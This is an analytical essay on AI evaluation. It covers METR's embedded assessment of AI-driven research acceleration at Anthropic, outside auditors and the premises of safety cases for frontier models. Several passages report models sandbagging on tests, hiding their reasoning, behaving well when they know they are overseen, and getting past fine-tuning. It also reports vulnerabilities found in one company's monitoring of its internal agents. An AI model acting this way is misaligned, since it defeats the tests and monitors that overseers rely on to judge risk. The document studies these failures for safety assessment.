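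An evaluator can also depend on AI companies without being paid by them. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free tokens. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies provide access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

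### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Evaluators who work inside a company can correct impressions they formed from outside. METR had counted OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents as a reason for reassurance. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research then spent three weeks testing that monitoring from inside the company and found vulnerabilities in the system as it was on and before July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

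METR's work at Anthropic lasted longer, from August 12 to October 29, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. It examined how much AI had sped up the company's research. A faster pace would give testers less time between models to find dangerous abilities, and developers less time to prepare safeguards.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index combining scores from many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the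 data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

Internal access mattered because Anthropic had unreleased models. With public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the unreleased models make that harder to believe, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR also learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's staff, which is a better guide to the pace of research than its public launch date.

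METR could rule out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but said this guess was substantially uncertain.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing items include estimates of progress in training methods and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction affected its findings, but it couldn't do the same for anything Anthropic never showed it. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between safety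 and improving its models' abilities.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much larger number, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two figures could both be roughly right. Suppose researchers' labour and the computation for their experiments matter equally, so the rate at which they find better methods grows with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling that rate without more computation then takes four to nine times as much labour, and Cotra thinks it takes even more because new ideas get harder to find. But the equal weighting is an assumption. If labour counted for 70%, 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour would be enough, so the agreement between the two figures is weak support for either.

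### A threshold of two

A factor of two matters because Anthropic's policy uses it as a threshold. As Cotra summarises the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI automation is a plausible cause. METR used a slightly different baseline, the average pace over a fixed period. If that period was unusually slow, METR's factor would overstate how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

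In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was significant but less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

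The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so the public statement was accurate as a central estimate but misleading about how close the company was to its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

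In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought it already had. She works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence, so her view rested on the public report. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

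The policy allows acting on an expectation, which is prudent when proof might come too late, but outsiders then have to evaluate a forecast. METR saw forecasts of a future model's results but could not publish the details.

### Auditors by the end of the year

On December 3, 2026, the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by December 31. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The deadline implements an accord that companies signed with President Trump in September, and the commitments are voluntary.

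A company can meet a deadline for hiring an auditor without anyone completing an audit. Hiring one also doesn't determine how much the auditor will see, how long the work will last, or who decides what gets published. Anthropic has gone further than the accord's general pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

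Auditors also need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that plans for auditing have advanced faster than the science, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers' policies in 2025 on how well they defined the level of risk the company would accept, and none reached 25%. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed such a policy and still be unable to say how much risk remained. Minimum standards for the six companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

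## Whether a safety case can close the gaps

A safety case requires the developer to write out the claims its conclusion depends on, which gives auditors specific claims to check. In *Safety Cases*, the conclusion is that the chance of a catastrophe while a system is in use is below an agreed limit, such as 0.1%. No single test can establish that, so developers have to combine test results with claims about what the results mean.

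The paper compares four kinds of argument to reasons a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant, just as a model may lack the ability to do harm. He may be in jail, as a capable model may be under effective restrictions. He may be honest. Or the head of a security company may vouch for the diamond's safety, a role the paper gives to trusted future AI advisers.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, and that this argument would stop working as models became more capable. OpenAI's Astra has crossed the company's Critical threshold for hacking, so a safety case for its hacking ability has to rest on restrictions or the model's good behaviour. Developers still use the inability argument for other dangers, such as fully automated research.

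### From a top claim to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out an inability argument for hacking in detail. The template, which researchers from GovAI and AISI wrote together, breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support them directly. It also records "defeaters", which are known reasons why a claim might be false. One branch runs roughly as follows:

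1. Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The model would not make attackers more effective at known kinds of attack.
3. In particular, it would not help a technical person without security training to attack critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in the field could.
4. It can't reach the apprentice's level on two sets of exercises, one on finding software flaws and one on exploiting them.
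5. It scored below that level on both.

Testers can observe only the last of these. A separate branch covers new kinds of attack, which nobody can test for in advance because nobody can describe them. For these attacks, the developer relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a plan for taking the model offline quickly.

### The premises of an inability argument

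The step from a low score to a safe release needs at least five premises.

**The developer has identified every serious threat.** Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. But some attack methods are secret, and an AI system acting on its own might find one that no person has considered.

**The exercises are valid substitutes for real attacks.** This claim requires that any model able to carry out the attack can also succeed at the exercises. If there is another way to carry out the attack, a model could fail every exercise and still be dangerous. Commercial pressure may also lead evaluators to pick tasks that the model does badly. The template considers the choice of tasks and the pass mark, but assumes without evidence that nothing else about the exercises matters.

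**A safety case depends on testers having drawn out enough of the model's ability.** Goemans and colleagues recommend improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort brings little gain. In AISI's later hacking tests, scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. A government attacker might also have a private collection of software flaws to fine-tune the model on.

**The model did not underperform on purpose.** In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that current models were very unlikely to be capable of underperforming on purpose, or sandbagging. OpenAI has since found that Astra can sandbag undetected when told to. The template's main safeguard is fine-tuning on correct solutions. In AISI's final auditing game, this exposed only one of the two sandbagging models.

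**A model's capabilities can change after release.** *Safety Cases* gives the example of a model that can't help make a biological weapon until it is trained further on hundreds of conversations with biology professors, which supply the missing steps. Users may also build better scaffolds. A developer can watch for such changes and withdraw the model, but Goemans and colleagues note that it has strong incentives not to, and that harm might happen before it could respond.

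Writing these premises down would have helped Heron's developer. A reviewer who reached the premise about ability would have seen that testers had allowed one attempt per exercise and left out software that an attacker could easily get. The reviewer could have asked for a better test without knowing how large the elicitation gap was. But the written case would not have revealed the size of the gap, even if the developer had confidently stated that the premise was true.

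### Adding up the doubts

Suppose that a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the first four premises, and that they are independent. The chance that all four are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81, or 81%.

Adding the fifth premise at the same confidence reduces this to 77%. These figures describe confidence in the argument. If a premise is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the model may still be harmless.

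Whether the premises are independent matters less here than one might expect. A more cautious method adds up the chances that each premise is false. With four premises and a 5% chance of each being false, the total is 20%, so the chance that all four are true is at least 80%, however they are related. That chance is 95% if the premises are either all true or all false.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both methods to a small part of the hacking template. That part claims that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days, with one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. They invented confidence levels of 60%, 90% and 80% for these steps and assumed some doubt about the links between them. Multiplying the confidence levels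 gave 20% confidence in the whole claim, and adding up the doubts gave zero. To reach 95%, each of the claim's seven components would need about 99.3% confidence, and a full safety case would have more components.

A figure like 99.3% has no obvious source. Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts and estimate the chance that each of the template's eight defeaters was true. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%. The estimate for the eighth, that a scheming model could get past fine-tuning, was 19%. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but the models could be making the same mistakes each time. Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the case to remove many of the doubts about it.

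If a developer replaces one vague premise, held at 95% confidence, with three careful ones at 95% each, multiplying them lowers its calculated confidence to 86%, even though the argument may have improved. Requiring a high total therefore gives developers a reason to leave doubts out. Barrett and colleagues still think the calculation is worthwhile because it helps developers find the doubts that matter most.

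### Doubt about the argument itself

A safety case may also contain a mistake that nobody has listed as a defeater. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) is the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is sound.

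Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in a million. A reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and that the risk would then be 10%. The overall risk is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in 1,000, which is 1,000 times the developer's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. If the developer improved its calculation and got one in a billion, the total would hardly change.

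A 1% chance of error is probably optimistic for an AI safety case. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. If each of the four premises is 95% likely to be true, there is a 19% chance that at least one is false. Even if the risk in that case were only 1%, the total would be about 0.19%, which is above the 0.1% limit that *Safety Cases* uses as an example.

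The 10% figure is harder to defend, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If the risk after an error were one in 10,000, the total in the example would be only about two in a million. For example, Ord and colleagues describe a safety study that put the risk of a US particle collider destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed that the study had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. The corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion.

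Ord and colleagues argue that when the claimed risk is tiny, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. This is their reply to the objection that an unknown error could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than claimed. They also respond to the objection that no argument could ever be good enough because some doubt will always remain. They say a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, because both would have to be wrong.

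### Whether better tests would be enough

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists ten assumptions behind using tests to argue that AI is safe. Three concern existing models and match the premises about threats, exercises and elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify these three for misuse, because evaluators would only need to be at least as thorough as the attackers. They see no clear way to justify them for an AI system that acts on its own. The other seven assumptions concern forecasts about future models. One is that a milder ability will appear before the dangerous one, early enough for a test to catch it as a warning.

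Their companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, concludes that more thorough testing of the present kind can't set an upper bound on a model's ability, reliably forecast what future models will be able to do, or robustly assess the risk from autonomous systems. Forecasts can fail because a dangerous ability appears at the same time as the ability meant to warn of it, or because both appear between one test and the next.

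Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. They suggest that development should stop if the justification is inadequate. They also say that nobody can yet justify several of the assumptions, so a strict version of this rule would stop work on the most advanced models now. A regulator could instead require disclosure without halting development, which seems hard to object to as long as developers can withhold details that would help an attacker.

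Apollo Research drew a more hopeful conclusion from similar weaknesses. In *We need a Science of Evals*, Marius Hobbhahn called for making evaluation rigorous enough to support important decisions. There has been progress since. AISI reports scores as curves, blind audits measure how often auditors miss a planted trait, and OpenAI checks forecasts of behaviour against real use. These methods replace assumptions with measurements, but so far only for the set-ups tested, the traits planted and fairly common behaviours.

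Lower bounds are also useful on their own. When a model passes a test of a dangerous ability, its developer knows that the model needs protections, and governments have concrete evidence to act on. Barnett and Thiergart accept this, but they object when developers treat a lack of alarming results as evidence of safety without justifying the assumptions behind that inference.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and passing tests is only part of the argument that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues say that AI safety cases mostly rely on testers having found nothing wrong at the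 time of release. They want evidence from the whole process, including choices about training that limit dangerous abilities. This is good advice, but it can't fully close the gap with aviation, because aircraft engineers can predict the effect of a design change much better than AI developers can predict the effect of a change in training.

### Published cases and their reviewers

Developers write their own safety cases and usually want to release the model, so they may overlook weaknesses without meaning to. *Safety Cases* recommends that outside experts write an opposing "risk case", as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Barrett and colleagues also favour outside challengers, and mention a missile defence system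 in which external reviewers found a risk of accidental launch.

Anthropic has published several documents that resemble safety cases. In 2025 it argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe. It examined nine ways this could happen, such as hiding flaws in code or corrupting the training data of later models. It also argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The evidence included ability tests, an alignment audit, experiments with planted traits and the behaviour of released models.

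METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. METR thought that a model might pursue a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing anything down, so the conclusions about its goals and about monitoring might be overconfident. METR also found it unclear which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. The list of issues shrank from 23 to 12 between drafts, partly because Anthropic revised its report. Anthropic largely agreed with the review but did not endorse every concern.

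METR had also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. OpenAI answered a similar checklist for GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers increased confidence that the test results were not misleading. These checklists are close to what Barnett and Thiergart asked for, except that METR could not publish Anthropic's answers.

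The case for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was weaker because it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest probability anyone could choose was "<50%". Someone who thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months would have given the most reassuring answer. Five people at first gave a less reassuring answer, and Anthropic followed up with them but not with the others. This could have biased the result, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure. Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that it would help decide whether the model had reached a threshold.

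Some outside reviews are less detailed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

A published case can also rest on a factual error by the developer. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use. It then raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". Readers of the earlier rating could have allowed for such an error only by keeping some doubt about the whole argument.

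### Whether different kinds of evidence fail together

Ord and colleagues give an example of how separate arguments can support each other, with each one covering the case in which the previous one fails. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. According to a safety study, such black holes should evaporate at once. If that was wrong, they would probably keep an electric charge, which would make them behave differently from the dangerous kind. And if that was wrong too, natural collisions in space should already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

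A developer might combine ability tests, readings of a model's internal activity and monitoring during use. If each method misses a dangerous model 20% of the time and the misses are independent, any two methods will both miss it 4% of the time, and all three will miss it 0.8% of the time.

Now suppose that half of each method's misses have a shared cause. For instance, 10% of dangerous models might hide well enough to evade every method. If each method still misses 20% of dangerous models overall, it misses about 11.1% of the remaining 90%.

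| Methods used | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 4% | 11.1% |
| Three | 0.8% | 10.1% |

With the shared cause, no number of extra methods of this kind can bring the miss rate below 10%.

Shared causes of failure are likely in practice. In the safety case for Opus 4, the reassuring claim about the model's goals depended partly on the claim that it couldn't hide its reasoning, so one mistake could have weakened both. A model that recognises that it is being overseen might behave well in tests and also keep its plans out of its written reasoning. Barrett and colleagues add that monitoring, revising the safety case and shutting a model down may all depend on the same staff and budget.

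Pieces of evidence are more likely to be independent when they don't all rely on the model's cooperation in the same way. For example, a developer could remove information about weapons from the training data and then test whether the model has that knowledge anyway. The model could mislead the testers by hiding its ability, but it could not have influenced what the developer removed before training. But the same specialists may decide what to remove and what to test, in which case both steps would miss any danger they overlook.
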